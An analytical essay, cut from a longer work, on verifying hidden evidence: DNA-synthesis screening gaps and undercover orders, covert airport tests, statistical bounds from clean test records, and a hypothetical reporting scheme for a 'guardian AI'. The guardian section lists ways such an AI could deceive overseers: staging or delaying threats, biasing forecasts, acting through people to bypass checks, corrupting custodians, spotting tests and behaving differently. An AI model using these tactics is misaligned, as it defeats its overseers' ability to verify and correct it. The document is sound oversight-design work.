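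They summarise each tool's performance with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a tool labels everything correctly, about 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it gets everything wrong. At the most demanding level in US guidance, the tools scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.8. The score doesn't show which kind of mistake a tool makes. In a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that misses 40 of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms scores 0.65. A tool that catches all the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 40 harmless ones gets the same score. The first tool could let through a toxin, while the second would inconvenience customers.

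The follow-up included only AI-designed variants that at least three of the four tools had caught in the original study, so it can't show how the tools would handle variants that had escaped most of them. Wittmann and colleagues say the tools' detection rates on their sample reflected those for the wider set of variants most likely to work. Checking this would require the full data, which are not public.

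### Evidence in the care of a custodian

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the data for both studies. Researchers requesting access must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the software that generated the variants. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

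This is a form of escrow with unusual release terms. A sealed report of a software flaw normally becomes public on a set date. The *Science* data have no such date, and Horvitz says only that there are provisions to declassify them "when risks subside". That makes sense for a hazard that may last for decades, but somebody will have to judge when the risk is low enough. The custodian must also outlast the hazard. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, and arranged for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

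Custody has a great advantage over publishing a hash, because suitable people can examine the evidence while it is still dangerous. An approved scientist could rerun the original study, look for mistakes and test a new screening tool on the same variants. Anyone else can read the published method and results, but has to rely on approved scientists to say whether the data support the results. A scientist who found a serious error might struggle to explain it publicly without breaking the agreement, just as secrecy limited what Senator Leahy could say about the NSA's list.

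The agreement can't solve the copy problem either, because only the recipient's promise and fear of the consequences protect a file once it has left IBBIS.

The custodian, IBBIS, isn't fully independent of the researchers whose work it holds. They paid for its endowment, and the follow-up paper lists IBBIS among its authors' institutions, along with several suppliers and makers of screening tools. This overlap may have been unavoidable, because repairing the tools in secret requires help from the people who make them. It is also less worrying than a security agency reviewing itself, since the team announced a failure of the industry's tools rather than a success. But a researcher who suspects that a patch doesn't work has to ask a committee at IBBIS for the data to prove it. The committee would be easier to trust if it included some people with no part in the project and published how many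 requests it had refused and why.

Outsiders have good reason to believe that the screening tools had a gap, because several competing companies changed their products to close it. It is less certain that the gap was dangerous. The variants existed only on computers, and a predicted shape doesn't guarantee a working toxin. Wittmann and colleagues cite a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggests that present AI tools may not be able to design a variant that both works and escapes a patched screening tool. That is reassuring about the patched tools, but less so about the danger in 2023, when screening was weaker. There is no public evidence that anybody tried to use the gap.

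Horvitz describes a discussion of the secrecy with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some participants wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while some wanted restraint. The public knows the outcome but can't weigh the arguments without knowing how much the files would help an attacker.

### Comparing an order with a hidden list

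Custody protects a finding after the research is done, but a screening service has to protect secrets it uses every day. The customer's order may be a trade secret, and the list of hazards would be useful to attackers. SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, checks orders against the list without revealing either one to the party that holds the other.

Hashing both and looking for matches leaves the list open to a guessing attack, because the software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces. In a commitment, a random number prevents this attack, but using a different random number for every piece here would stop two copies of the same piece from matching.

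Baum and colleagues solve this with a secret key $\kappa$ that neither the supplier nor the list's database holds. A group of separate computers, the keyservers, applies it for them. In simplified form, the software turns a piece of DNA $s$ into a point $M(s)$ on an elliptic curve. The supplier multiplies the point by a random number $r$ and sends the result to the keyservers, which multiply it by $\kappa$ and send it back. The supplier then removes $r$:

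$$\frac{1}{r}\,\kappa\,\bigl(r\,M(s)\bigr) = \kappa\,M(s).$$

With ordinary numbers, $M(s)$ might be 7, $r$ might be 3 and the key might be 5. The supplier sends 7 × 3 = 21, gets back 21 × 5 = 105 and divides by 3 to get 35. The keyservers never receive the 7. In this example the supplier could find the key by dividing 35 by 7, but on an elliptic curve, finding the key is the same kind of hard problem that protects a Bitcoin owner's secret number.

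The hazard list has gone through the same process, so the database contains only scrambled entries. The supplier sends $\kappa M(s)$, and the database reports whether it has an identical value. If it doesn't, the query reveals to the database how long the order was and perhaps that some pieces also appeared in other orders, but not what the pieces were. An attacker trying to decode the list by guessing would have to send every guess through the keyservers, which limit requests to the number a real DNA supplier might need.

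Anyone who had the key could make guesses without the keyservers, so no single computer has it. Each of the five keyservers has a share of the key, and any three can process a request together. They replace their shares every week or two, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change.

SecureDNA also gives the supplier a signed and dated record of how much DNA it screened and which version of the list it used. A supplier can show this to a regulator or a court without revealing the order. The record doesn't prove that the supplier made the same DNA that it submitted for screening. Baum and colleagues assume that commercial suppliers want to comply, and say that software alone can't stop one that doesn't. For benchtop DNA synthesizers, they recommend tamper-resistant hardware that won't start until the screening result arrives.

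The system's developers tested it on more than 150,000 anonymised past orders from the United States, Europe and China, containing over 67 million letters of DNA. It would have refused 0.27% of the orders without proof of authorisation. Thirty of those refusals (about one order in 5,000) were false alarms. The developers report that it missed none of the controlled sequences. This is good evidence that the system wouldn't bother customers much, though the developers ran the test themselves. It is much weaker evidence that the system would catch an attacker, because these were ordinary orders and few if any customers were likely to be hiding something.

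Because the list is secret, an outsider can verify that a supplier used the version of 1 March but can't verify whether that version was any good. Baum and colleagues note that governments could screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging that it exists. Almost nobody could then criticise the entry or notice if it was missing.

They also suggest that suppliers could keep scrambled records of their orders, while trusted authorities each hold part of the expired keys and release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for the source of the DNA. This would help only if the supplier that made the DNA had been using the system.

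### Thirty-six shipments from thirty-eight suppliers

In 2023 Esvelt's team at MIT tested the industry's defences by placing orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) described the test to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. The FBI had approved it. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six suppliers shipped DNA, and everything ordered was legal to sell.

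The result was only partly a failure of detection, though news reports treated it as one. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) says that for most suppliers, the researchers couldn't tell whether the screen had missed the order or somebody had noticed it and shipped it anyway. Several IGSC members told them afterwards that they had noticed the orders but shipped them because they were legal. Some added that they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they demanded authorisation. Only one of the 36 suppliers had asked for evidence that a third party had approved the work.

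The test measured whether an unauthorised stranger could obtain the material, not how well the software works. Access is probably the more important question for public safety. But the two problems need different remedies, and an overseer who knew only the number 36 might pay for better software when the solution was a law regulating suppliers.

Several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to the suppliers, the team tried again with eight American firms outside the consortium. All eight shipped, and none asked for authorisation or checked the buyer's identity. The researchers told suppliers about the results privately and waited more than 90 days before publishing. Some makers of commercial screening systems said they would update their products. According to Edison and colleagues, a French law had more effect, because after it became widely known in 2024, many suppliers with French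 customers adopted screening tools they had earlier declined. They call this a natural experiment but give no figures.

Esvelt is also one of SecureDNA's developers, which is a reason to be careful with the 2026 paper's recommendation of SecureDNA as part of the remedy. His role hardly affects the count of suppliers that shipped, since the FBI knew about the test in advance and suppliers could have objected if they hadn't shipped.

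The result described practice in October 2023, according to an article republished by UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, and suppliers may have improved since. But staff at IFP, a Washington think tank, report that they ordered a short piece of a dangerous virus's genome and had it delivered to their shared office with no questions asked, which suggests that not all suppliers have improved. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a larger test that EBRC, a consortium of biological engineers, planned for 2024 and 2025. EBRC would send suppliers test orders using customers and sequences that posed different levels of risk. In November 2025 EBRC (2025) asked the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties.

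EBRC planned to publish an anonymised report. This would keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, but it would also keep honest customers from learning, so a careless supplier wouldn't lose business. A regulator who saw the names could insist on improvements without making the names public.

A hidden hazard list would also allow a safer kind of test. The list's keepers could add a harmless, made-up sequence, and an inspector could order it. A supplier couldn't recognise the test without knowing the list, and if it filled the order, it would ship nothing dangerous. The test would show whether the supplier screens its orders and acts on the results, but not whether the rest of the list is well chosen.

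### Sixty-seven misses in seventy

Airports have been testing their defences this way for much longer. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, ABC News, 1 June 2015) reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 95% of trials. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers, failed 67 of the 70 trials, according to Reuters' *U.S. Tightens Airport Security After Screeners Fail Undercover Tests*. In one trial the alarm went off, but the officers who searched the tester didn't find his fake bomb.

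The numbers came from officials who had been briefed on the findings. GBH (2015) reported that Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, didn't confirm them and said the results were classified. The most authoritative public account is from John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee that November, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport. He said the failures involved technology, procedures and human error.

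Roth's account differs from the leaked one in two ways. ABC reported tests at dozens of airports, but Roth said there were eight. ABC also said the testers were "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system, while Roth said they were auditors with no special knowledge or training. The Washington Times (2015) thought this undercut the department's explanation for the failures. The second difference matters more because if amateurs got through almost every time, trained attackers would presumably have done at least as well.

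Johnson reassigned the TSA's acting head. He also ordered new screening procedures, retraining for all officers, retesting of the equipment and more covert tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. The agency later opened a training academy.

The TSA already knew about these weaknesses and had not fixed them. Roth told Congress that the agency's internal tests had given similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. His office had also reported in 2014 that the screening of checked baggage was no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment. The leak made the problem much harder to ignore, but it can't have been the only cause of the reforms, since Johnson had called in the TSA's leaders within a day of receiving the preliminary results.

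The inspector general tested the checkpoints again in 2017. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) identifies weaknesses in the officers' performance and the equipment but gives no failure rates. Fox 32 Chicago's *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds* reported the leaked miss rates as over 70%, according to CBS News, and around 80%, according to ABC News. ABC News also said the office had made eight new recommendations, which were classified too. If the second round was about as large as the first, luck would not easily explain a fall from 96% to 80%. But the testers may have used easier methods, and the public can't check. In June 2019 DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that its tests still revealed "persistent and troubling problems".

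Johnson complained that the numbers in such reports "never look good out of context". A more serious argument for secrecy is that some attackers may stay away because they think the checkpoints work, and a published miss rate of 95% would show them they are wrong. Still, a rate reveals far less than a description of how the testers got through, and the TSA classifies both. An agency that published its rates only in good years would be practicing selective opening, and attackers could learn to infer a bad year from its silence. It could instead commit each year's rate to an outside custodian and promise to publish it after a fixed period for repairs, whatever the rate was.

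### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a defence misses a share $p$ of test threats, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$, the formula that Google's team used for its hidden circuit. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

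If a defence has caught all $n$ tests, its miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Tests, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A defence with a miss rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that a defence that passes them all has a miss rate below 1%. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

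Showing that a defence is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. The 70 airport tests, if independent, put the true miss rate between about 88% and 99%, which was precise enough to show that something was wrong. To show that the TSA missed fewer than one threat in a thousand, the auditors would have needed about 3,000 tests without a miss. Small samples can still mislead in either direction. Eight shipments from eight suppliers support only the conclusion that similar firms would ship at least 69% of the time.

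Independent tests are hard to arrange. If an inspector sends the same sequence to the same screening program 300 times, she has effectively run one test, because the program will give the same answer each time. Ten tests of one tired officer on one shift also provide less evidence about an airport than ten tests on different days. The tests must also be indistinguishable from real cases. A supplier that recognised the testers' address could refuse their orders and fill everybody else's, and an AI might learn to recognise tests from much subtler signs.

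### Attackers nobody has counted

Planted orders measure how often a screen catches a threat, but not how often attackers try to get past it. If ten attackers a year try to get past a screen that misses 1% of them, one will get through about every ten years. If nobody tries, even a very good screen prevents nothing. People disagree about which case is closer to the truth for synthetic DNA. Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* quotes some experts who think that making a virus this way is still too difficult for most scientists and that fears of an attack are often overblown.

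By 2015, no terrorist had brought down an airliner from a US airport since September 2001. An agency could have presented those years as evidence that its checkpoints worked, but the airport tests suggest that the checkpoints would have stopped very few people carrying a bomb. Either hardly anyone had tried, or intelligence work, fear of being caught and other defences had kept them away. A planted test can rule out one explanation for a period without attacks, but it can't show which of the others are true.

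The bound of $3/n$ also applies only to threats like those tested. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the congressional audit office, found that the TSA had improved its covert tests but needed to base more of them on risk, by choosing tests that reflect the most likely or most damaging attacks. This helps with known dangers, but to cover new ones the testers would have to imagine what an attacker will think of next.

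The ricin variants of 2023 show how badly a clean test record can mislead. If a supplier had passed 300 tests that year, all using natural sequences, its customers could have claimed with 95% confidence that it missed less than 1% of dangerous orders. But the supplier could have passed every test and still missed about 11% of dangerous orders if its screen missed nearly all AI-designed variants and only one attacker in ten used them.

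## A reporting scheme for a guardian AI, tested step by step

People ran all the defences described so far, and others with similar abilities could check their work once they had access to it. A guardian AI might be more capable than anyone who checks it. It could understand the threats, and perhaps its principals' tests, better than they do. No such system exists, but the tools from the earlier cases can be combined into a reporting scheme for one and the scheme examined for weak points in advance.

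### Where the idea comes from

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that technology was letting ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that governments were too slow to stop them. He proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous inventions while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent successor within 200 years. His journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a guardian that would block far more powerful AI permanently.

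Goertzel would give the guardian a strong inhibition against anything a large majority of people would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This rule lets the guardian act in secret and judge for itself what people would have thought.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described something similar in more abstract terms in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A superintelligent machine could be one, and people might hardly notice it, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security. He thinks the main danger is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

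One reason to want a guardian AI is the possibility, raised in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that some future invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing and cooperation. One of his examples is a biological discovery that could start a pandemic killing billions if it were used maliciously even once. Stopping every possible attacker might require constant surveillance of everyone, which he calculates would take less than 1% of world income if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in this way.

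Bostrom also imagines the physicist Leo Szilard finding a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard can't persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A guardian AI that had stopped a pandemic would face the same dilemma every time it reported to its principals.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building any safe superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a nanny would be easier, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, principals who can't solve those problems shouldn't build a guardian, however good its reports. A reporting scheme would be most useful if the builders had good but inconclusive reasons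 to trust the guardian.

### The scheme and its sources

The scheme below is an illustration assembled from known tools, not a published design. Several of its parts resemble proposals for checking international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check one another's large AI projects. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like a data centre's power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

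Those proposals check how people use AI, whereas this scheme checks an AI's account of its own actions. Whistleblowers and interviews are less useful here because a guardian that works alone has no staff to report on it or be interviewed. The scheme also assumes that governments have agreed to run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements by controlling hardware, similarly sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also help those trying to evade restrictions, which is a reason to discuss weaknesses only in general terms.

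Suppose the guardian reports that it stopped an engineered pandemic in May. A small group had altered a virus and was about to release it. The guardian locked the group's laboratory by remote control and told the police where to find them. It can't publish its file, because the file contains the genetic sequence of the virus and the signs that gave the group away. The scheme has six steps:

1. Sensors that other people control sign their data as they record it.
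2. The guardian commits to its report before it acts.
3. Nine custodians each receive a share of the file.
4. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an agreed model, run on the committed data, predicts a disaster.
5. A panel opens some reports, chosen at random.
6. The custodians release the file when the hazard has lapsed.

### Signed data from sensors others control

The evidence that the threat was real might include a DNA supplier's order records, tests of a city's sewage and readings from the laboratory's equipment. Each instrument signs its data with a key that the guardian doesn't have, so the guardian can't edit the readings afterwards and the evidence doesn't depend on its honesty.

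It does depend on preventing the guardian from controlling the instruments. Goertzel's nanny would be connected to surveillance systems everywhere, so its principals would need to give it read-only access to certain sensors. Even then, a signature is evidence only of what reached the sensor. A capable guardian might arrange for a sensor to measure the wrong thing, or corrupt the sensor's software before it signs the reading.

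The best defence is to use several kinds of instrument, from different makers and controlled by rival governments, because it is harder to falsify all their readings consistently than to corrupt one instrument. Some of the evidence should also be physical. If a laboratory keeps frozen sewage samples, technicians can test them again years later with equipment that didn't exist when the guardian made its claim.

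But the guardian might have caused the threat or let it grow. It could have encouraged the group through an intermediary, or waited until May to stop a plot it could easily have ended in January, so that its success would look more impressive. Every reading would be genuine, the virus would be real and people would have died if nobody had acted, but the guardian would still deserve no credit. Courts face a similar question when an undercover police officer has supplied both the plan and the equipment for a crime.

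To detect this, principals need a record of the guardian's actions as well as the plotters'. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network connections of a group of AI computers and captures the traffic for later checks, in a way that both sides can trust. After the arrests, investigators could search such a record for contact with the plotters. The plotters could also help, since they know who encouraged them, even if they don't know who was behind it.

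The record would not cover computers the principals don't know about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task and consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Encouraging a few plotters might take much less computing power. A deliberate delay is easier to expose, because the signed data show when the first warning signs reached the guardian, and reviewers can ask why it waited until May.

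### A sealed report before the action

Just before it locks the laboratory, the guardian records in a sealed file what it has seen, what it expects the group to do and what it is about to do. It publishes the file's hash, and an outside service timestamps it. If the police then find the virus at the location given in the file, that is good evidence that the guardian knew about it and didn't invent the story afterwards.

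A guardian could seal thousands of contradictory files as easily as one, so the principals should accept only entries in a single numbered register. They also need to prevent actions that have no entry. Doors, robots and other machines under the guardian's control could reject any command without a receipt from the register. Sealing a file takes a fraction of a second, so the guardian would have time to do it even in an emergency.

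The principals would want assurance that the machines refuse such commands, even if the makers keep their software secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a secret program always obeys a public rule. The rule here might be "never carry out a command before its receipt has arrived". The proof covers every possible run of the program, whereas testing can try only some of them. The method defines events that would have to recur forever in any run that breaks the rule. For each situation the program can reach, the prover sets a finite limit on how many of those events can still follow. If every limit is valid, no run can break the rule. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the limits are valid without revealing the program.

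Within two hours, the general version of the method could handle systems with about 4,000 possible states. A version for programs of a simpler form could handle about two million, which is roughly the number of combinations of 21 on-off switches. The method might therefore work for an electronic lock, but a guardian AI has far too many states for it.

The guardian could also bypass the machines by acting through people. For example, it could persuade a landlord to change the laboratory's locks, and no machine would be involved that requires a receipt. Principals could treat any unrecorded attempt to influence people as a serious breach, and the network taps might have captured the conversation. But somebody would have to recognise its purpose among everything else the guardian said that day.

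### Nine custodians, any five of whom can open the file

A hash doesn't preserve the file, and a guardian that had lied would have a reason to lose it. The scheme therefore splits the file among nine custodians so that any five can reconstruct it, while a group of four learns nothing about its contents.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on a fact about curves. Two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and the guardian picks the line $y = 7 + 3x$, which has a height of 7 at $x = 0$. It gives the first custodian the height at $x = 1$, which is 10, and the second the height at $x = 2$, which is 13. Together they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it must start at 7. Either custodian alone has one point, and lines through one point can start anywhere. To require five custodians, the guardian uses a curve that takes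 five points to determine. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a share doesn't even hint at the size of the secret.)

Five colluding custodians can therefore leak the recipe for the virus. If five lose their shares, the remaining four can't open the file, and it stays locked for good. Changing the number required reduces one of these risks only by increasing the other:

| Custodians needed to open | Colluders who can leak the file | Losses that lock it for good |
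|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

A custodian who refuses to cooperate has the same effect as one who has lost his share, until he changes his mind. In the 5-of-9 arrangement, a guardian that wanted to hide a false report would have to win over five custodians or destroy five shares. Gradual losses are less of a problem. OpenMined notes that a large enough group of shareholders can admit new ones, so the custodians can replace missing shares while at least five remain.

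If each custodian had a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least five were corrupt would be about 1 in 1,100. At 30% each, it would be about 1 in 10. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a guardian that persuades one careful official may persuade four more with the same argument, and one with access to surveillance could learn what each of them wants or fears. Principals can make it harder for the guardian to corrupt several custodians by choosing them from rival countries, keeping their names from the guardian and forbidding it to contact them. A guardian that watches everyone might still learn the names.

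The guardian could also hand out faulty shares from the start. Versions of Shamir's method let custodians check their shares against published values, so they can tell immediately whether the shares are consistent. With that check, this step would establish that the principals can recover one particular file without the guardian's consent, but not that the file's contents are true.

### What a proof about a simulation proves

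The principals can't read the file yet, but they want to know whether it describes a disaster. Suppose they have agreed on a computer model $M$ that takes evidence about a threat and estimates how many people would die if nobody acted. Let $x$ be the sealed file, $r$ the random number sealed with it and $c$ the published commitment. The guardian proves in zero knowledge that it has an $x$ and an $r$ for which

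$$c = H(x, r) \quad \text{and} \quad M(x) \geq 1{,}000{,}000.$$

Anyone can check this proof without learning anything else about the virus.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software for proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank shows an auditor that its approved credit-scoring model produced a given score from approved data, without revealing the model. The proof identifies the model by its hash, so the bank can't substitute a different one. The bank also proves that its input belongs to a hash tree of the approved data. In the pandemic case, the principals could have the proof check the sensors' signatures. They could also require the file to contain every reading from the named sensors for the period, so the guardian couldn't leave out a message in which the group abandoned its plan.

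Scaramuzza and colleagues could prove the output of an image-recognition model with 3.5 million parameters in less than eight seconds on a powerful desktop computer. A detailed epidemic simulation could require much more computation. The researchers' software also has to round the model's numbers, which can introduce errors of up to about 0.1%. If the number of new infections were off by that much in each of twenty rounds of infection, the final error would be about 2%, much smaller than the uncertainty about a new virus.

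That uncertainty is the main problem. If each patient infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new infections in the twentieth round. If each infects 1.5 others, it leads to about 3,300. Experts might consider both assumptions equally reasonable, yet the results differ about 300-fold. The model would also need to include the chance that the group would have carried out its plan, which no sensor measures.

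The proof shows that the guardian computed $M(x)$ by running the agreed program, provided that the proof software has no bugs like those Trail of Bits found in Google's. Even a perfect proof can't show that $M(x)$ matches $Y_c$, the number of people who would have died if the guardian had done nothing.

A guardian could take advantage of this gap without a single false reading. It may be the best epidemic modeller in the world, so its principals might ask it to help write the model, and it could bias the result. It could also exploit the model's mistakes without changing the model. Suppose the guardian watches 10,000 suspicious groups, and the model is right on average but overestimates the danger from some of them. If the guardian acts against the groups with the highest predictions, it will tend to pick ones whose danger the model overestimated, and its record will look better than it is.

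The best reply is to have several rival teams write models without the guardian's help and finalize them before the threat appears. The guardian would then prove how many of the models predict a disaster. The teams could test their models on natural outbreaks, including those that died out on their own. They should also run them on a random sample of the groups that the guardian left alone and check how often the predictions came true. These tests would expose a general tendency to exaggerate, but they wouldn't show much about how well the models predict engineered pandemics, because nobody would let one spread to test a forecast. If all the teams make the same mistake about engineered pandemics, their agreement will look like confirmation.

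### Opening reports at random

So far nobody except the guardian has read the file. In the fifth step, a panel of cleared experts opens some of the reports. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same principle to auditing companies that train or run AI models for customers. The company commits to a record of its work, and the auditor then checks a sample. The commitment has to come first, because a guardian that knew which reports the panel would read could make sure those were honest.

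Suppose the guardian has filed 200 reports, of which 20 are false, and the panel opens 20 at random. The first report has a 180 in 200 chance of being true. If it is true, the next has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that the panel finds at least one false report is

$$1 - \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \cdots \times \frac{161}{181} \approx 89\%.$$

If there is only one false report, the chance is 20 in 200, or 10%.

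| False reports among 200 | Chance of opening at least one if the panel opens 20 | If it opens 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% |
| 20 | 89% | 99.8% |

Opening reports at random therefore works well against frequent lying but can easily miss a single well-chosen lie. If only one of the 200 reports is false, the panel would have to read 190 to have a 95% chance of opening it. The panel could instead open every report that makes a very large claim, such as the one about the pandemic, and sample the rest. However, each report it opens lets more people see how to make something dangerous.

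These figures also assume that the panel recognises every false report it reads. If it recognises only half, the 89% falls to about 65%. A guardian more capable than the panel can write each file to suit its readers and anticipate their questions. The panel should therefore start with the signed sensor data and write down its own conclusions before it sees the guardian's account. It could also ask two groups to do this separately and compare the results. These steps protect the panel from a persuasive story, but they do not help if the threat is so technical that nobody on the panel can follow the evidence.

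Another AI might be able to review the guardian's report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI systems could review sensitive information without revealing it to the other side, if AI becomes capable and safe enough. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a possible setting for such a review, in which agreed software examines a hidden model inside specially protected hardware and releases only a single overall result. But the principals would still have to decide whether to trust the reviewing AI. If it came from the same company as the guardian, the two could share faults. A weaker, older system that people have studied for years might be a better reviewer than the most capable one available, even though it would miss more.

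The guardian might also try to influence which reports are chosen. To prevent this, several rival institutions could each seal a random number, reveal the numbers together and use the sum to decide which files to open. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one institution chose its number honestly and none can back out after seeing the others' numbers.

### Tests that the guardian recognises

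Principals can check the reports the guardian has filed by opening some at random. To find out whether it misses threats or invents details about them, they could plant harmless imitations, as inspectors do when they test DNA suppliers with imitation orders. A clean record over enough tests would put an upper limit on the guardian's error rate, but only if it treated the tests like real threats.

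Scaramuzza and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which car software behaved differently under test conditions than on the road. One safeguard against this is to keep the tests secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that could run a secret test on a secret model and reveal only the result, so that the developer couldn't train the model to behave safely on those tests alone.

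Such secrecy prevents a guardian from preparing for a test, but the guardian might still recognise one, especially if it had access to worldwide surveillance and could watch the testers set up the imitation. Principals could instead test a copy of the guardian in a sealed laboratory, where it can't observe the outside world. But the copy might notice that its world is smaller than it should be. Evidence about a committed copy also doesn't show that the same version is running outside, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap.

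The best tests may be real threats that people discovered without the guardian. Suppose an intelligence agency learns of a plot from an informant. It seals a short note about the plot, deals with it in the usual way, and afterwards asks the custodians whether the guardian had filed a report and whether the details match the note. Since the plot is real, there is no fake for the guardian to recognise. But the method covers only threats that people can find for themselves, and the guardian's main purpose would be to find the threats they can't.

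Uncertainty helps the principals too. A guardian that wants to pass the tests but can't distinguish them from real cases has to behave well in both. If it were certain that some cases were real, it could behave badly in those. The most serious threats might be the easiest to recognize as real, because no tester would dare to stage them convincingly.

### Release when the hazard lapses

The virus might stop being a special danger once a good vaccine is widely available, or other scientists might publish the same discovery, as Bostrom expects would have happened with Szilard's. The custodians could then release the file, and anyone could compare it with the hash, rerun the models and check the guardian's account against police and court records. The prospect of release would also make lying riskier from the start, since later readers may have better tools than the panel and no reason to protect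 the guardian.

The principals would need to decide when the hazard has lapsed, but the guardian would probably be the leading expert on that question. It could always describe another way the file might help an attacker, and people who know less about biology would struggle to refute the claim.

A fixed release date would take the decision away from it. The custodians could still vote for a delay, but each delay would be short and the votes public. This works for the dates, the sensor records and the guardian's forecast. It would be reckless for the genetic sequence, because if the custodians deadlocked, a recipe for a pandemic would be published automatically. A hash tree lets them release the file in pieces, so they could require a vote to release the sequence and let the rest come out automatically.

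Outsiders would then soon learn when the guardian knew about the group and what it did. They couldn't test whether the virus was dangerous until the custodians released the sequence, which might take decades. Until then, the public would have to rely on the panel for the most important part of the claim, that many people would have died.

### If the guardian can break the cryptography

All six steps rely on cryptography to some extent, and AI systems have started to find weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports two main results from Claude Mythos Preview.

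The first concerns HAWK, a digital signature method that its designers hope will withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. The model found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't a specialist in the field. The attack cuts the work needed to break the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, from about $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. The designers would have to double HAWK's key size to restore the original security.

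The second result concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model found an attack on seven rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

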